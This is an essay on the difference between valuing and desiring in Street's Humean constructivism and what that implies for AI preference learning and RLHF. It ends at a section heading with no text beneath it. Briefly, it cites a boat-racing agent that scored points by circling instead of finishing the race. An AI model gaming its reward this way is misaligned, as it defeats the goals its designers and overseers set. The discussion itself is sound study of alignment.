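# Valuing versus desiring in Humean constructivism, and what preference learning captures

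## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Humean constructivism is a theory in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral and other normative claims are about and what could make them true. It holds that a person's reasons for action depend on what that person values. The philosopher Sharon Street gave the theory its best-known form in a series of papers beginning in 2008. In her view, valuing something involves judging that one has reason to pursue it, while merely wanting it does not. Preference learning is a family of artificial intelligence techniques in which engineers fit a model of people's preferences to records of what those people choose, compare or say, and then use the model to guide an AI system. Companies often market the result as a system aligned with human values. That description is accurate only if the records carry information about what people value,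 as opposed to what they want, and a person's values and wants can differ.

Suppose Mara watches short videos on her phone past midnight. She judges that she has no good reason to, and that she has good reason to be rested in the morning. She has deleted the app twice and reinstalled it both times.

Mara has a *desire* to watch the next clip, meaning a state that inclines her towards watching whether or not she thinks there is any reason to. She *values* being rested. Valuing, in Street's sense, is taking oneself to have reason to pursue, protect or respect something. A *normative judgment* is a judgment about what one has reason to do, or about what is good or worthwhile. A *disowned desire* is one that moves a person although she judges that it gives her no reason to act, or although she would rather it did not move her. Mara's desire for the clips meets the first condition, and the deletions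 suggest that it also meets the second. Most desires are not disowned. Someone who wants a coffee and thinks it worth having both desires and values it, so a record of the purchase is decent evidence of both. But an observer who counted Mara's viewing minutes would conclude that she cares more about clips than about sleep.

### Reasons that depend on what a person values

On Street's view, things are valuable because people value them. A person's *evaluative standpoint* is everything that person takes to be a reason for something. Given this standpoint and the non-normative facts, a consideration is a reason for the person to act if the judgment that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of the person's other judgments about reasons. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, glosses this as dependence on what the person in fact values. The view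 is "Humean" because it doesn't specify any values that every valuer must share. Kantian constructivists argue that some moral commitments follow from any standpoint. Humeans deny this and accept the uncomfortable consequence that a perfectly coherent Caligula who values torturing people for fun would have reasons to torture them, an example given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*.

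Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, separates two ways a person can still be wrong about her reasons. First, she can get the facts wrong. Street imagines a creature that values only its own survival and finds a plant that it doesn't know is poisonous. The creature has a reason not to eat the plant, whether or not it ever finds out. Second, she can hold a judgment that fails by the standard of her other judgments. If Mara judges that she must be rested tomorrow, and she will not be unless she sleeps now, then she has a reason to put the phone down, even if she tells herself that one more clip is worth it. When two such judgments conflict, Street gives priority to the one that the person holds more strongly and that is more central to what she values. Greif objects that this leaves less room for error than it seems to, because the theory cannot identify which value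 judgments are incorrect without bringing in normative assumptions of its own.

Because the theory derives reasons from valuings, the reasons it assigns someone depend on which attitudes count as valuing. If desires count, Mara's pull towards the clips gives her some reason to go on watching, and a strong enough pull may outweigh the case for sleep. If only normative judgments count, the pull gives her no reason to watch, and all her reasons favour going to bed.

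Street's papers contain both a wide list of attitudes and a narrow one. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a Harvard seminar handout, takes the wide list from her discussion of realism, where "evaluative attitudes" include desires, approval and disapproval, unreflective tendencies and normative judgments. Her constructivism rests on the narrow list, the normative judgments, and the handout describes her equation of valuing with judging as controversial. The rule about priority complicates working from data, because how strongly Mara holds a judgment differs from how strongly she feels an urge, and a phone can record the effects of the urge far more easily.

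### How AI systems learn what people prefer

Engineers turned to preference learning because objectives are hard to write down. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an AI agent that researchers trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game. It scored highly by going round in circles and never finished the race. Specifying what a person cares about looks hopeless if a programmer cannot specify even a boat race, so it is natural to have the system learn it from people. The data come in three kinds.

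The first is behaviour, such as clicks, viewing time, purchases and the movements of an expert at work. Economists call a ranking inferred from choices a *revealed preference*. In AI the classic method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm takes a record of someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) that would make that behaviour the best choice. Many different reward functions always fit the same behaviour, a difficulty that Ng and Russell named "degeneracy" in 2000. Gabriel adds that choosing among them may be impossible without controversial assumptions about how rational people are. Mara's viewing would make sense if she cared more about clips than sleep, but it would make equal sense if she cared more about sleep and had poor self-control after midnight. An algorithm will consider the second explanation only if its designers have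 allowed for people who act against their own priorities. Her record also includes two deletions and two reinstallations, but it doesn't show which of these acts she endorses.

Language models mostly learn from a second kind of data, *pairwise comparisons*. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers give a model a prompt and have it produce two responses. A rater picks the one that better meets the researchers' criterion, and the dataset labels that response "chosen" and the other "rejected". The researchers use many such pairs to fit a *reward model*, a learned function that tends to give preferred responses higher scores, and then adjust the language model until it produces high-scoring responses. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, uses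 the same sort of pairs without a separate reward model. The rater need not be anyone who will use the system, and in many recent projects the rater is another language model. Even a human rater who marks one answer as more helpful may be applying the researchers' instructions and recording nothing about what she herself wants.

A *stated preference* is a ranking or wish that a person reports when asked, in a survey, an interview or a message to a chatbot. Asked over breakfast, Mara would say that she wants to stop watching at night. Unlike her viewing time, her statements can include her reasons and whether a choice has her *endorsement*, meaning her approval on reflection. But she can say she wants to stop without acting on it, and she may be telling the interviewer what sounds respectable.

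### Six things an AI system could be aligned with

No kind of data settles what the system should aim at. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, distinguished six possible targets for alignment, mostly with a single user in mind. The right-hand column of the table applies each one to Mara at half past midnight.

| Target | The system does what... | Mara's case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the user tells it to do | It plays another clip if she asks for one |
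| Expressed intentions | the user means by what she says | It plays the sort of clip she had in mind |
| Revealed preferences | her behaviour shows that she prefers | It keeps the clips coming |
| Informed preferences | she would want if rational and well informed | It depends on whether the urge would survive |
| Interests | is objectively best for her | It probably stops, for the sake of her sleep |
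| Values | it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines this | Unclear, since late nights may raise no moral question |

Gabriel has three objections to using revealed preferences as a target for alignment. People prefer things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or a steep discounting of the future. They have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. They also adapt to deprivation, so that someone with few opportunities learns to want little. Mara's case is closest to the first objection, but it does not depend on harm, because she would see no reason to watch the clips even if they did her no damage. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) comes closer to her situation when it notes that a person may click on a link even though doing so neither benefits her nor reflects her values. It also describes current alignment practice as relying heavily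 on what people's choices suggest they want.

Appealing to informed preferences would solve the problem for some people. Someone who watches late because she does not know what it does to her sleep would want something else if she knew. But Mara already knows, and Gabriel points out that on Hume's account full information and sound means-end reasoning are compatible with any end, so a better-informed Mara could still want the next clip as much as she does now.

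In the last row, "values" has a narrower meaning than Street's "valuing". Gabriel means moral values: roughly, facts about what is good or bad and what ought to be promoted or, since people dispute whether there are such facts, beliefs about them. Street's valuing also includes Mara's judgment that she has reason to be rested, which is hardly a moral belief. So none of the six targets exactly matches Street's valuing. The sixth comes closest if we drop its restriction to morality and set aside society's definition. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticizes Gabriel's definition for a different reason, that it is too vague to put into practice, and offers a narrower one: values are criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental.

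### What alignment researchers have meant by values

Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 400 papers in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They adopted Gabriel's list of six targets and observed that researchers often use the terms for them interchangeably.

Smart and colleagues tried to measure the confusion in an August 2026 review. They started from four papers with more than 1,000 citations each, including *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited this group, sorted them by citation count, and discarded those that used the term "value alignment" only in passing, which left 94. Two co-authors annotated each paper against 13 questions, most of which offered two opposed answers and "not applicable".

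By their count, 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values. Most (82%) used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% treated principles as the basis of values instead. Despite the missing definitions, 90% treated values as measurable.

The 82% figure describes one very influential tradition better than it describes alignment research as a whole, because three of the four starting papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, and papers that cite them are likely to use the same methods. Annotators also had to choose between "revealed preferences" and "prescribed principles", and neither naturally fits a paper based on asking people what they took to be good reasons.

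The annotators agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper used preferences or principles, with a kappa of 0.47. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.) They agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a paper defined value at all, with a kappa of only 0.22. Kappa tends to be low when most answers fall on one side, as they did here, and the review also reports an adjusted kappa of 0.50. Still, two careful readers differed on about one paper in four over whether it contained a definition, so it seems safest to read "79%" as "a large majority". Agreement was lower on other questions, such as whether a paper treated values as static or changing, where it was 51%. The review gives average agreement as around 85%, but the rates it lists for individual questions average about 70%.

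One of the four starting papers shows that the vocabulary of preference fits the data only loosely. Ouyang and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on following instructions, wrote that their procedure aligned a language model with the *stated* preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values. Smart and colleagues trace the same kind of training to the economic theory of *revealed* preference. Both descriptions are partly right, because a rater who picks the better of two answers is making a choice and also answering a question.

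Even if preferences are not values, they could be good evidence of values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences carry information about all of these and can serve as proxies for values, though not as the target of alignment. This is plausible for much of what people choose. It is less plausible for Mara's choice at half past midnight, which does not seem to come from anything she takes to be a reason. A system that treated that choice as a proxy for her values would be wrong about what she values. How often preference data mislead in this way depends on what valuing is, and on whether Street is right that it requires a judgment about reasons. It also depends on which data, if any, could show an observer that a person values a thing and does not merely want it.

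## Street's claim that valuing is judging that one has reasons

In "Coming to Terms with Contingency" (2012), Street attributes much of the resistance to theories like hers to critics' mistaken assumption that if value depends on people's attitudes, the attitude must be desire. She bases her theory on valuing instead. In a passage quoted in Walden's *Practical Reason Not as Such* (2018), she writes that valuing has "greater structural complexity than the attitude of mere desiring". We tend to think of a desire as having a single object, such as a donut, being rich or being liked, whereas valuing links one specific thing to another. For example, Street experiences the fact that a friend lent her a car two months ago as "counting in favor of" agreeing to the favour the friend now asks, and someone's youth and inexperience as ruling out a harsh reply.

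Street's definition of a reason in "Constructivism about Reasons" (2008) has the same structure. As Guardo quotes it, a reason is always some fact X that is a reason for a person A to do Y. A desire for a donut supplies a Y, getting the donut, but no X that counts in favour of getting it. The same is true of Mara's pull towards the next clip. If she takes the fact that she must get up at seven as counting in favour of putting the phone down, she has both an X and a Y.

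Valuing can't differ from desiring only in complexity. A craving can be very specific, such as one for the next clip by a particular cook, and be no closer to a judgment about reasons. In both the car case and the harsh reply case, one thing counts for or against another, and a craving lacks this however detailed its object is.

Walden objects that Street does not say which complex attitudes count as valuing, so a reader could include nearly everything that shapes a person's behaviour. Walden imagines Igor, who waits his turn at a museum without weighing any ends. Igor sees a row of idle people as a queue and joins it, and it never occurs to him to walk past them. Walden argues that a social norm is guiding Igor, and that we cannot reduce its influence to anything he values, wants or fears. This matters for interpreting records of behaviour, because much of what people do with their phones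 is probably closer to Igor's queueing than to valuing or desiring. Mara, for example, may open the app simply because that is what she does in bed.

### The Rome case

In *Applications in Metaethics*, the philosopher Selim Berker sets out a more exact test from Street's 2008 paper. It involves three judgments: that one has conclusive reason, meaning reason enough to settle the matter, to get to Rome immediately; that getting on a plane is the only way to do so; and that one has no reason at all to get on a plane. Street holds that nobody can make all three at the same time and in full consciousness. A person who reports all three does not value getting to Rome, so she is not making a mistake about her reasons. In a passage that Greif quotes, Street compares her to a "parent" who has no children and so is not a parent.

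Street intends this as a point about what valuing is, not as advice to be coherent. In "What Is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?" (2010), she says she relies on intuitions about "what is and isn't recognizably a case of valuing". Mitchell (2023), in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, draws a parallel with belief. If a man announces that he sincerely believes Homer wrote the *Iliad*, and adds that Homer did not write it, we conclude that he doesn't have the belief he claims to have, not that he has a false belief about Homer.

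The test excludes only people who see *no reason at all* to take the means while fully aware of what they are thinking. A woman who stays home because she dreads flying still values getting to Rome if she grants that she has reason to board. So does someone who sees no reason to fly because he hasn't yet found out that the trains are on strike. An observer who saw only that neither of them boarded would learn very little about what they value.

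Suppose we replace the judgment about Rome with a desire. A woman badly wants to be in Rome tonight because a man she used to love lives there. She knows that she can get there only by plane, but she judges that she has no reason at all to board one, since the visit would do nobody any good. It is conceptually possible for her to really want to go while thinking that her desire gives her no reason to. Such disowned desires could not exist if the Rome test applied to desires as it does to valuings.

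A stricter comparison would also replace the judgment about the plane, so that the woman wants to be in Rome, knows that she must fly, and has no inclination to fly. This is harder to make sense of. If a desire inclines a person towards something, and she is not at all inclined to take the only route to it, we may suspect that she has only an idle wish. So desire may have its own means-end condition. But that condition concerns what she is inclined to do, while the condition on valuing concerns what she takes herself to have reason to do. Mara meets both conditions, since she is inclined to tap the screen to get the next clip and sees reason to put the phone down so that she will be rested.

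Two desires can also conflict indefinitely without either being defective. The woman may want equally to be in Rome tonight and to stay at home. But someone who judges that she must get to Rome and that she has no reason to board the plane has to give up one of those judgments once she sees that the plane is the only way to get there.

### Why Street builds on valuing

Since valuings put this kind of pressure on one another, some of a person's valuings can show that another is mistaken. Street wants her theory to allow that people can be wrong about their own reasons, so she needs an attitude with this feature.

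Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, discuss Street's example of Ann, who values counting blades of grass above all else but sees no reason to buy a calculator. On Street's view, Ann does have a reason to buy one, because it would help her count. This example does not yet favour valuing over desire, since a philosopher who based reasons on desires could say that Ann has the same reason because she wants to count grass.

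The case of Alex, a smoker, is better evidence. Alex has made a judgment about how to trade present pleasure against future health. Street points out that he may also take himself to have strong reasons to complete certain projects in his seventies, for which he will need good health. If so, she writes, he may be "underestimating how important his future health is to him". A craving for a cigarette cannot be mistaken in this way. A rival craving can outweigh it but cannot show that it is incorrect.

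Street does not treat valuing as a kind of belief, even though ordinary beliefs also correct one another, because she holds that normative judgments are "by their nature motivating" and ordinary beliefs are not. Mitchell illustrates the difference with a mother in a hunter-gatherer society whose child is ill. She learns that a fig tree is growing across the river. This belief moves her only because she already judges that she ought to find nourishing food for the child, and that judgment prepares her to act on whatever she learns about where food is.

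On the constructivist account, valuing gives a person some motivation without guaranteeing any effect on her choices. Mitchell describes an alcoholic who sincerely judges that he owes it to himself and his family to go to rehab. He must be at least somewhat motivated to go, but his compulsion to drink may be so strong that he never does. A record of his purchases might therefore contain no sign of what he values.

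Berker thinks Street would do better to call normative judgments an unusual type of belief. If they are not beliefs, she has to deny either that anyone can know a normative truth or that knowing something involves believing it, and either denial would count against her view. Calling them beliefs that motivate would preserve both features she wants, but she would then have to explain how a belief can motivate by its nature.

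### Whether her usages fit together

The wide list of "evaluative attitudes", which includes both desires and normative judgments, comes from Street's 2006 Darwinian argument against realism. Realists hold that some normative truths are independent of all our evaluative attitudes. Street argues that realists cannot satisfactorily explain how those truths relate to attitudes that evolution has shaped.

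The wide list of attitudes is enough for an argument against realism, because the claim that normative truths are independent of people's attitudes would be just as false if those truths depended on desires. The constructivist theory has to specify which attitudes fix a person's reasons, and Street chooses normative judgments. She can consistently argue about the whole class of attitudes in one paper and build on part of it in another. But the argument against realism does not support her choice of normative judgments, since a philosopher could accept every step of it and still base reasons on desires. The case for valuing has to come from what Street says about correction and motivation.

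A less comfortable difference between the papers concerns judgment and experience. The 2006 list separates judging that something is a reason from the tendency to *experience* it as counting in favour of an action. In 2012 Street explains valuing in terms of such experiences. By 2016, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she was using "valuing" as a philosophical term for a wide range of attitudes and experiential states. A person can have such an experience without making the matching judgment. Late at night the next thumbnail may strike Mara as calling for a tap, even though she judges that she has no reason to tap it. This isn't valuing if valuing requires a judgment, but it may be if an experience is enough, and then part of her urge belongs to her evaluative standpoint. The reading that requires a judgment seems to suit the 2008 theory better, since the definition of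 a reason there mentions only judgments.

Berker objects to the stricter reading for a different reason. The equation he calls controversial moves from valuing something to judging it valuable, and then to judging that one has reason to promote it. A person might judge a stranger's beetle collection valuable and see no reason to do anything about it herself. Street's 2008 paper contains the beginnings of a reply. She allows that people express normative judgments in many terms, including "ought", "goodness", "worthwhile" and "what makes sense", and she treats them all as judgments about reasons. This accounts for differences in wording, but it does not establish that someone who judges a thing valuable thereby values it, which several rival theories of valuing deny.

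Berker also complains that "judgment" is ambiguous and that Street pays too little attention to this. The word can mean the act of judging or the content judged, something in the mind or something said aloud, a passing thought or a standing disposition. The last distinction matters for Mara, who may not be thinking about sleep at all at half past midnight. If valuing required a conscious thought, she would stop valuing being rested whenever a clip absorbed her and start again when it ended. Mitchell avoids this by including dispositions in a person's standpoint. On that reading, Mara never stops valuing being rested during the night, provided that she would judge that she had reason to be rested if the question came up.

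### Depth, and Beth's bowl of chili

A person's judgments about her reasons can conflict, and Street needs a way to settle which prevails. Berker shows why with the case of Beth, who has a fatal peanut allergy and does not know that the bowl of chili in front of her contains peanuts. Beth judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the chili, and also that she has conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life.

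Suppose that whenever someone judges that she has conclusive reason to pursue an end, she has conclusive reason to take any necessary means to it. Beth judges that she has conclusive reason to live a long life, and leaving the chili alone is a necessary means to that, so she has conclusive reason to leave it. But she also judges that she has conclusive reason to eat it, so the same principle gives her conclusive reason to eat it, and she cannot have conclusive reason to do both. A weaker principle, on which she has only *some* reason to take the means, avoids the contradiction, because people often have some reason to do a thing and some reason not to, but it doesn't determine what Beth should do.

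Street solves this by adding that a person has conclusive reason to take the means only if doing so does not conflict with anything she "more deeply" judges she has reason to do. The depth of a judgment depends on how strongly she holds it and how close it lies to the centre of her web of normative judgments. Beth's judgment in favour of a long life presumably supports many others, about her work, her family and what she eats on other days, while very little depends on her judgment in favour of eating this bowl of chili. So she has conclusive reason to leave the chili, although she doesn't know this and would sincerely deny it.

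The depth of a judgment is different from the felt strength of a desire. If Beth had not eaten since the previous day, she would be hungrier, but her judgment in favour of the chili would be no more central to her values. Mitchell, though a sympathetic writer, blurs this distinction. He explains that, other things being equal, stronger evaluations give a person stronger reasons, but his example is a lawyer who "really, really wants" a job at a larger firm. This does no harm in the lawyer's case, where the desire and the judgment probably strengthen together. For Mara they diverge, and anyone who measured the depth of her judgments by the strength of her urges would rank her reasons in reverse order.

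Street does not say how to combine strength with centrality, and the outcome of some conflicts between values depends on how they are combined. Greif describes a closeted lesbian for whom being gay is a single strong value. It conflicts with several somewhat weaker ones, including her religious commitments and her fear of rejection. Greif argues that the concept of valuing is too imprecise to determine whether we should compare the strong value with each of the others in turn or with all of them together.

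Berker thinks the problem is more serious than imprecision. Street says that her theory relies on no substantive normative assumptions, only on what valuing involves, yet the claim that deeper judgments should prevail looks like a normative assumption. Street answers this objection in a footnote. She says that deep judgments take priority only because we are asking about this agent's reasons and not someone else's, and we should in an important sense identify the agent with what she most strongly and centrally values. Berker responds that even if Beth is in some sense identical with her deepest values, it takes a further normative claim to say that her identity determines her reasons.

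Greif reaches a similar conclusion by applying Street's own test. Joe values long-term health more than he values smoking, but he starts from the wish to smoke and infers that he need not live so long. If the priority of stronger values were part of what valuing is, then Joe would have stopped valuing, just as the person in the Rome case has. That seems wrong. Joe is valuing badly, perhaps irrationally, but he is still valuing. (Bratman raises a related worry, that Street's means-end principle itself has no settled formulation.)

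Berker argues that even the step from what a person has reason to do by her own lights to what she really has reason to do relies on a substantive assumption. Suppose Beth's brother judges that she has conclusive reason to become a doctor, and medical school is the only way to become one. By his lights, Beth has a reason to go to medical school, but nobody would infer that she actually has one. The inference looks much better when the judgment is Beth's own, but only because we already think that a person's own judgments have an authority over her reasons that her brother's judgments lack.

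These objections seem to succeed against Street's claim to have made no normative assumptions. They are weaker against her distinction between valuing and desiring, which does not depend on that claim. One can find it plausible that a person's deeper judgments should prevail while admitting that this is a substantive view. Using the theory to work out what a particular person has most reason to do raises a more practical problem, because Street offers no scale for measuring how deep a judgment is.

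### Whether valuing is only a kind of desire

In 2012 Michael Ridge complained that constructivists had not produced an approach to metaethics that is "at once thoroughgoing, novel, and plausible". Schwartz and Velasco group him with James Lenman and Allan Gibbard, who also conclude that constructivism turns into a form of expressivism. Expressivists hold that normative judgments express practical attitudes rather than describe normative facts. Lenman starts from Street's concession that normative terms express a state of mind different from ordinary belief. He concludes that this state must be noncognitive, meaning that it does not aim to represent how things are.

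A critic can go further and argue that valuing is itself a kind of desire, since many philosophers use "desire" broadly for attitudes that move people without representing the world. If valuing is such an attitude, Street has based reasons on desires after all, and her contrast between valuing and desiring is a contrast between two kinds of desire. An expressivist can avoid this conclusion by taking some other attitude as basic, as Gibbard does with decisions and plans. But a defender of Street must still explain what makes valuing different.

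Schwartz and Velasco try to rescue constructivism by distinguishing two kinds of judgment that Street conflates. The content of Ann's plan is *to buy a calculator*. The claim that Ann *ought* to buy a calculator is about her plans and beliefs, and it is true if they together entail buying one. Someone who makes that claim is describing what follows from Ann's attitudes, not expressing a plan, so constructivism stays distinct from expressivism.

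This version is a problem for anyone who wants to keep desires out, because a person's reasons follow from her whole set of attitudes, and the examples include desires. A traveller who wants to get to Amarillo, for instance, has most reason to drive, given her other "desires for convenience and safety". Schwartz and Velasco add that, in the broadest sense, a person has a reason to do something if anything in her set of attitudes could explain her doing it. Mara's urge explains her watching, so it gives her a reason to watch unless a theorist has a principled way of excluding urges from the set.

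Street's theory can distinguish valuing from desiring even if both belong to the same broad family. A person cannot go on valuing an end while judging, in full awareness, that she has no reason at all to take the necessary means to it. Mara, however, still feels drawn to the clips most nights while making that judgment. Whether to call valuing a sophisticated desire is partly a matter of labels, but Street disagrees in substance with a theorist who holds that every desire, even a simple urge, gives a person a reason.

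### What Mara's urge contributes

Mara's judgment about being rested belongs to her standpoint and gives her a reason to stop watching. She passes the Rome test, because she sees reason to put the phone down. She can value being rested and still fail to put it down, just as the alcoholic can see a point in rehab and still drink. Her judgment about sleep probably also connects with what she thinks about her job, her health and her temper in the morning, which gives it some depth.

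The urge adds no judgment to this standpoint, so it does not by itself give her any reason to watch. It can still affect her reasons as a fact about her circumstances. If the urge is so strong that resolving to stop never works, then deleting the app or leaving the phone in the kitchen becomes a necessary means to being rested, and she has reason to frustrate the urge in this way. She could instead have reason to satisfy it if ignoring it would keep her awake for an hour and watching one short clip were the quickest way to sleep.

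If Mara instead thought that half an hour of amusement after a hard day was worth having, she would value the enjoyment, as Alex values the pleasure of smoking, and would have to weigh it against sleep. Its weight would come from her judgment about the enjoyment, and a stronger urge to watch would not by itself increase it. Many people who watch late at night are probably in this position, so their viewing is evidence that they value the enjoyment, though perhaps not of how much they value it.

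Mara's reinstallations are harder to interpret. Greif imagines that Alex, fully aware that his other values count decisively against smoking, says "To hell with it!" and decides to go on smoking indefinitely. Greif argues that Street has no way to tell whether Alex has gone against his values or changed them, and that if he has changed them, he is making no mistake. Similarly, when Mara reinstalls the app, she may be giving in to a desire that she still disowns, or she may, for that evening, have come to think that the clips are worth it.

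Street can partly answer this by appealing to the depth of a judgment. If Mara makes a judgment only with the phone in her hand and withdraws it by morning, it is unlikely to be central to her web of judgments, so it need not outweigh her judgment in favour of sleep, even if it is sincere. This helps with a brief change of mind, but not if she has gradually and lastingly come to care less about sleep. It also requires knowledge of her other judgments, which Greif supposes she is normally in the best position to report. The app's log of her viewing could be the same whether or not she had changed her mind.

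## Rival accounts of valuing, tested on hard cases

Many philosophers agree with Street that valuing something differs from wanting it, but they disagree about how. Each account makes a different part of Mara's record relevant. On some accounts, an observer should attend to what she says about her late nights when she is calm. On others, what she does about her own urges or how she feels the next morning matters more.

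The account closest to Street's is Watson's *Free Agency* (1975), which is more than thirty years older. Watson wanted to explain how someone can act intentionally but not freely. He held that to value something is to think it good, and that people sometimes want what they do not think good at all. For example, a squash player who is losing badly has an urge to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet, but he sees no benefit in the injury, not even a small one that is outweighed. Lasting desires can also be like this. Watson contrasts a celibate, who thinks sex worthwhile but abstinence more so, with a man who believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. Only the celibate thinks he gives up something of value by abstaining. An interviewer could draw the same distinction by asking Mara whether she would lose anything worth having if the app disappeared.

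Watson warns that we cannot tell from the object of a desire whether the desire comes from a person's values. Someone may want to eat because she is hungry, because she wants to be well nourished or because she enjoys eating, and she might buy the same lunch in each case. He also expects behaviour to be a poor guide, since people are disposed to pursue what they merely want as well as what they value. He therefore suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends she would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good and defensible life.

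Michael Smith's 1992 account is even closer to Street's. Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, quote him as holding that "valuing is believing valuable", where believing something valuable means believing that one has a normative reason to act in certain ways towards it. Unlike Street, Smith calls this state a belief.

### The unwilling addict

Other philosophers have tried to explain the difference between valuing and desiring using only desires. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, imagines three people with the same physiological addiction, all of whom take the drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to resist it, but fails. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls this last desire a *second-order volition*,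 a desire that a particular desire should lead to action. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires, but he does not care which prevails. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to renew his craving if it began to fade.

A log of doses could be identical for all three addicts. They differ in what they do, or would do, about the craving, so on this view Mara's deletions of the app are more informative than her viewing minutes. Flanagan gives a real example of the unwilling addict in *What is it like to be an addict*. He writes that he sincerely told himself, his loved ones and mental health professionals that he wanted not to use, and then used, "again and again".

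Frankfurt used second-order volitions to explain free will and what it is to be a person, not to explain valuing. He says that they express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences, and that a person may form them capriciously. Lewis explained valuing in terms of second-order desires in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989, reprinted in 1999). In a phrase that Jahn and Beck quote, he says that "valuing is just desiring to desire". This is part of his theory of value, on which something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. A person can therefore value something that is not a value. On this account, the unwilling addict does not value the drug, because he does not want to want it.

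One of Frankfurt's examples is a problem for Lewis's formula. A physician who treats addicts wants to feel a craving for their drug so that he can understand them better, but he has no wish to take it. He desires to desire the drug, yet it would be odd to say that he values it. A defender of Lewis could reply that the physician wants the craving only as a means of understanding his patients, and that valuing requires wanting a desire for its own sake. But this requirement may exclude some real cases of valuing, since someone who values exercise might want to want to run only because the desire would get her out of the house.

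Watson objects more generally that a second-order desire is just another desire, so adding it to a conflict only adds one more competitor. He asks why it should represent the person's own standpoint when the craving does not. Frankfurt answers that a person can commit himself decisively to one of his desires, which leaves no room for further questions at higher levels. Watson finds this arbitrary. He also thinks it gets the order of deliberation wrong, because people usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires they would like to be moved by. If Mara wants her desire for sleep to win, it is probably because she already thinks sleep is worth more than the clips.

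On Michael Bratman's account, as Jahn and Beck report it, a person values something when she desires it and has a "self-governing policy" of treating that desire as providing a justifying end when she deliberates about what to do. A policy covers many occasions, so it is harder to adopt on a whim than a passing second-order wish. The unwilling addict desires the drug but has no such policy, and he probably has a policy of giving the craving no weight.

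Hubin (2003), in *Desires, Whims and Values*, defends the view that reasons come from desires. But he finds it hard to believe that "alien" desires, those with which a person does not identify, give her any reason to act, and he says that the unwilling addict's craving is not among her values in any natural sense of the word. He describes values as desire-like states that are relatively enduring, relatively stable on reflection, and central, meaning that they explain many of the person's other desires. He does not offer this as an analysis, and the addict's case shows that it would need more work to become one. A craving can last for decades and explain many of the addict's other desires, such as those for money, privacy and the company of certain people, so only the condition about reflection excludes it.

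Hubin also describes a case that Street's theory handles awkwardly. Walking home in the rain from a formal occasion, he has a whim to take off his shoes and stamp through the puddles. He does not value puddle-stamping, but he seems to have some reason to do it. If only values gave people reasons, whims like this would give them none. Hubin proposes that any desire gives a person a reason unless it conflicts with her values. Mara's urge would then give her no reason to watch on a work night, but it might give her one on a free afternoon, even if she had no opinion about the clips' worth. Street would require a judgment in both cases. On Hubin's proposal, a system that served only what people value would miss some of their reasons, while one that served every desire would also serve some that give them no reason to act.

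None of these accounts implies that the unwilling addict values the drug, so the case does little to favour one over another. It does count against equating what people value with whatever moves them most strongly. The addict's motivation may not be an ordinary desire. A 2025 essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog argues that long-term drug use leaves a standing disposition that drug-related cues trigger directly, and that theories of addiction as a kind of desire therefore need revision. If that is right, we may learn more from a record of when an addict uses about which cues he met than about what he wants when they are absent.

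### Admiring a life one does not want

In *Aligning with the Good*, Mitchell-Yellin (2015) judges that ascetics who withdraw to the mountains to meditate have a worthwhile way of life. He does not want to live that way himself, and he is not particularly sad that he never will. If valuing something were simply thinking it good, he would value the ascetic life. Watson can partly avoid this result because he also holds that valuing something is, in part, wanting it in the appropriate circumstances. But he then needs both conditions, and his shorter formula, that valuing something is thinking it good, is misleading.

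On Smith's account, the admirer values the ascetic life as something to respect but not as something to pursue. He thinks he has reason not to interfere with ascetics, and perhaps reason to object if a government bans their way of life, but he does not think he has reason to become one. Street's account gives the same result, since valuing in her sense includes taking oneself to have reason to respect a thing. This result seems tolerable, provided that nobody treats the two kinds of valuing as interchangeable. Lewis, Bratman and Hubin can say more simply that he does not value the life, because he neither wants it nor wishes he wanted it.

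Samuel Scheffler designed his account with such cases in mind. In a summary that Jahn and Beck quote from his 2011 work, valuing something involves at least four elements:

- a belief that it is good, valuable or worthy;
- a susceptibility to a range of emotions about it, depending on the context;
- a disposition to experience those emotions as merited or appropriate;
- a disposition to treat certain considerations about it as reasons for action when deliberating.

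A woman who values a friendship believes that it is a good one, worries when her friend is ill, thinks that the worry is fitting, and takes the illness as a reason to visit. The admirer of the ascetic life has little beyond the belief that it is good. Scheffler complains, with some force, that theories like Smith's leave out emotional vulnerability. We would doubt that someone valued a friendship if she could list the reasons for maintaining it but felt nothing when it ended.

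The ascetic case matters for anyone who learns about people by asking them. A person asked which careers or hobbies are worthwhile can name far more than she is attached to, because thinking well of something takes almost no effort. A researcher who recorded her answers as her values would list many more values than she would recognise as her own.

### Bratman's objection to Street

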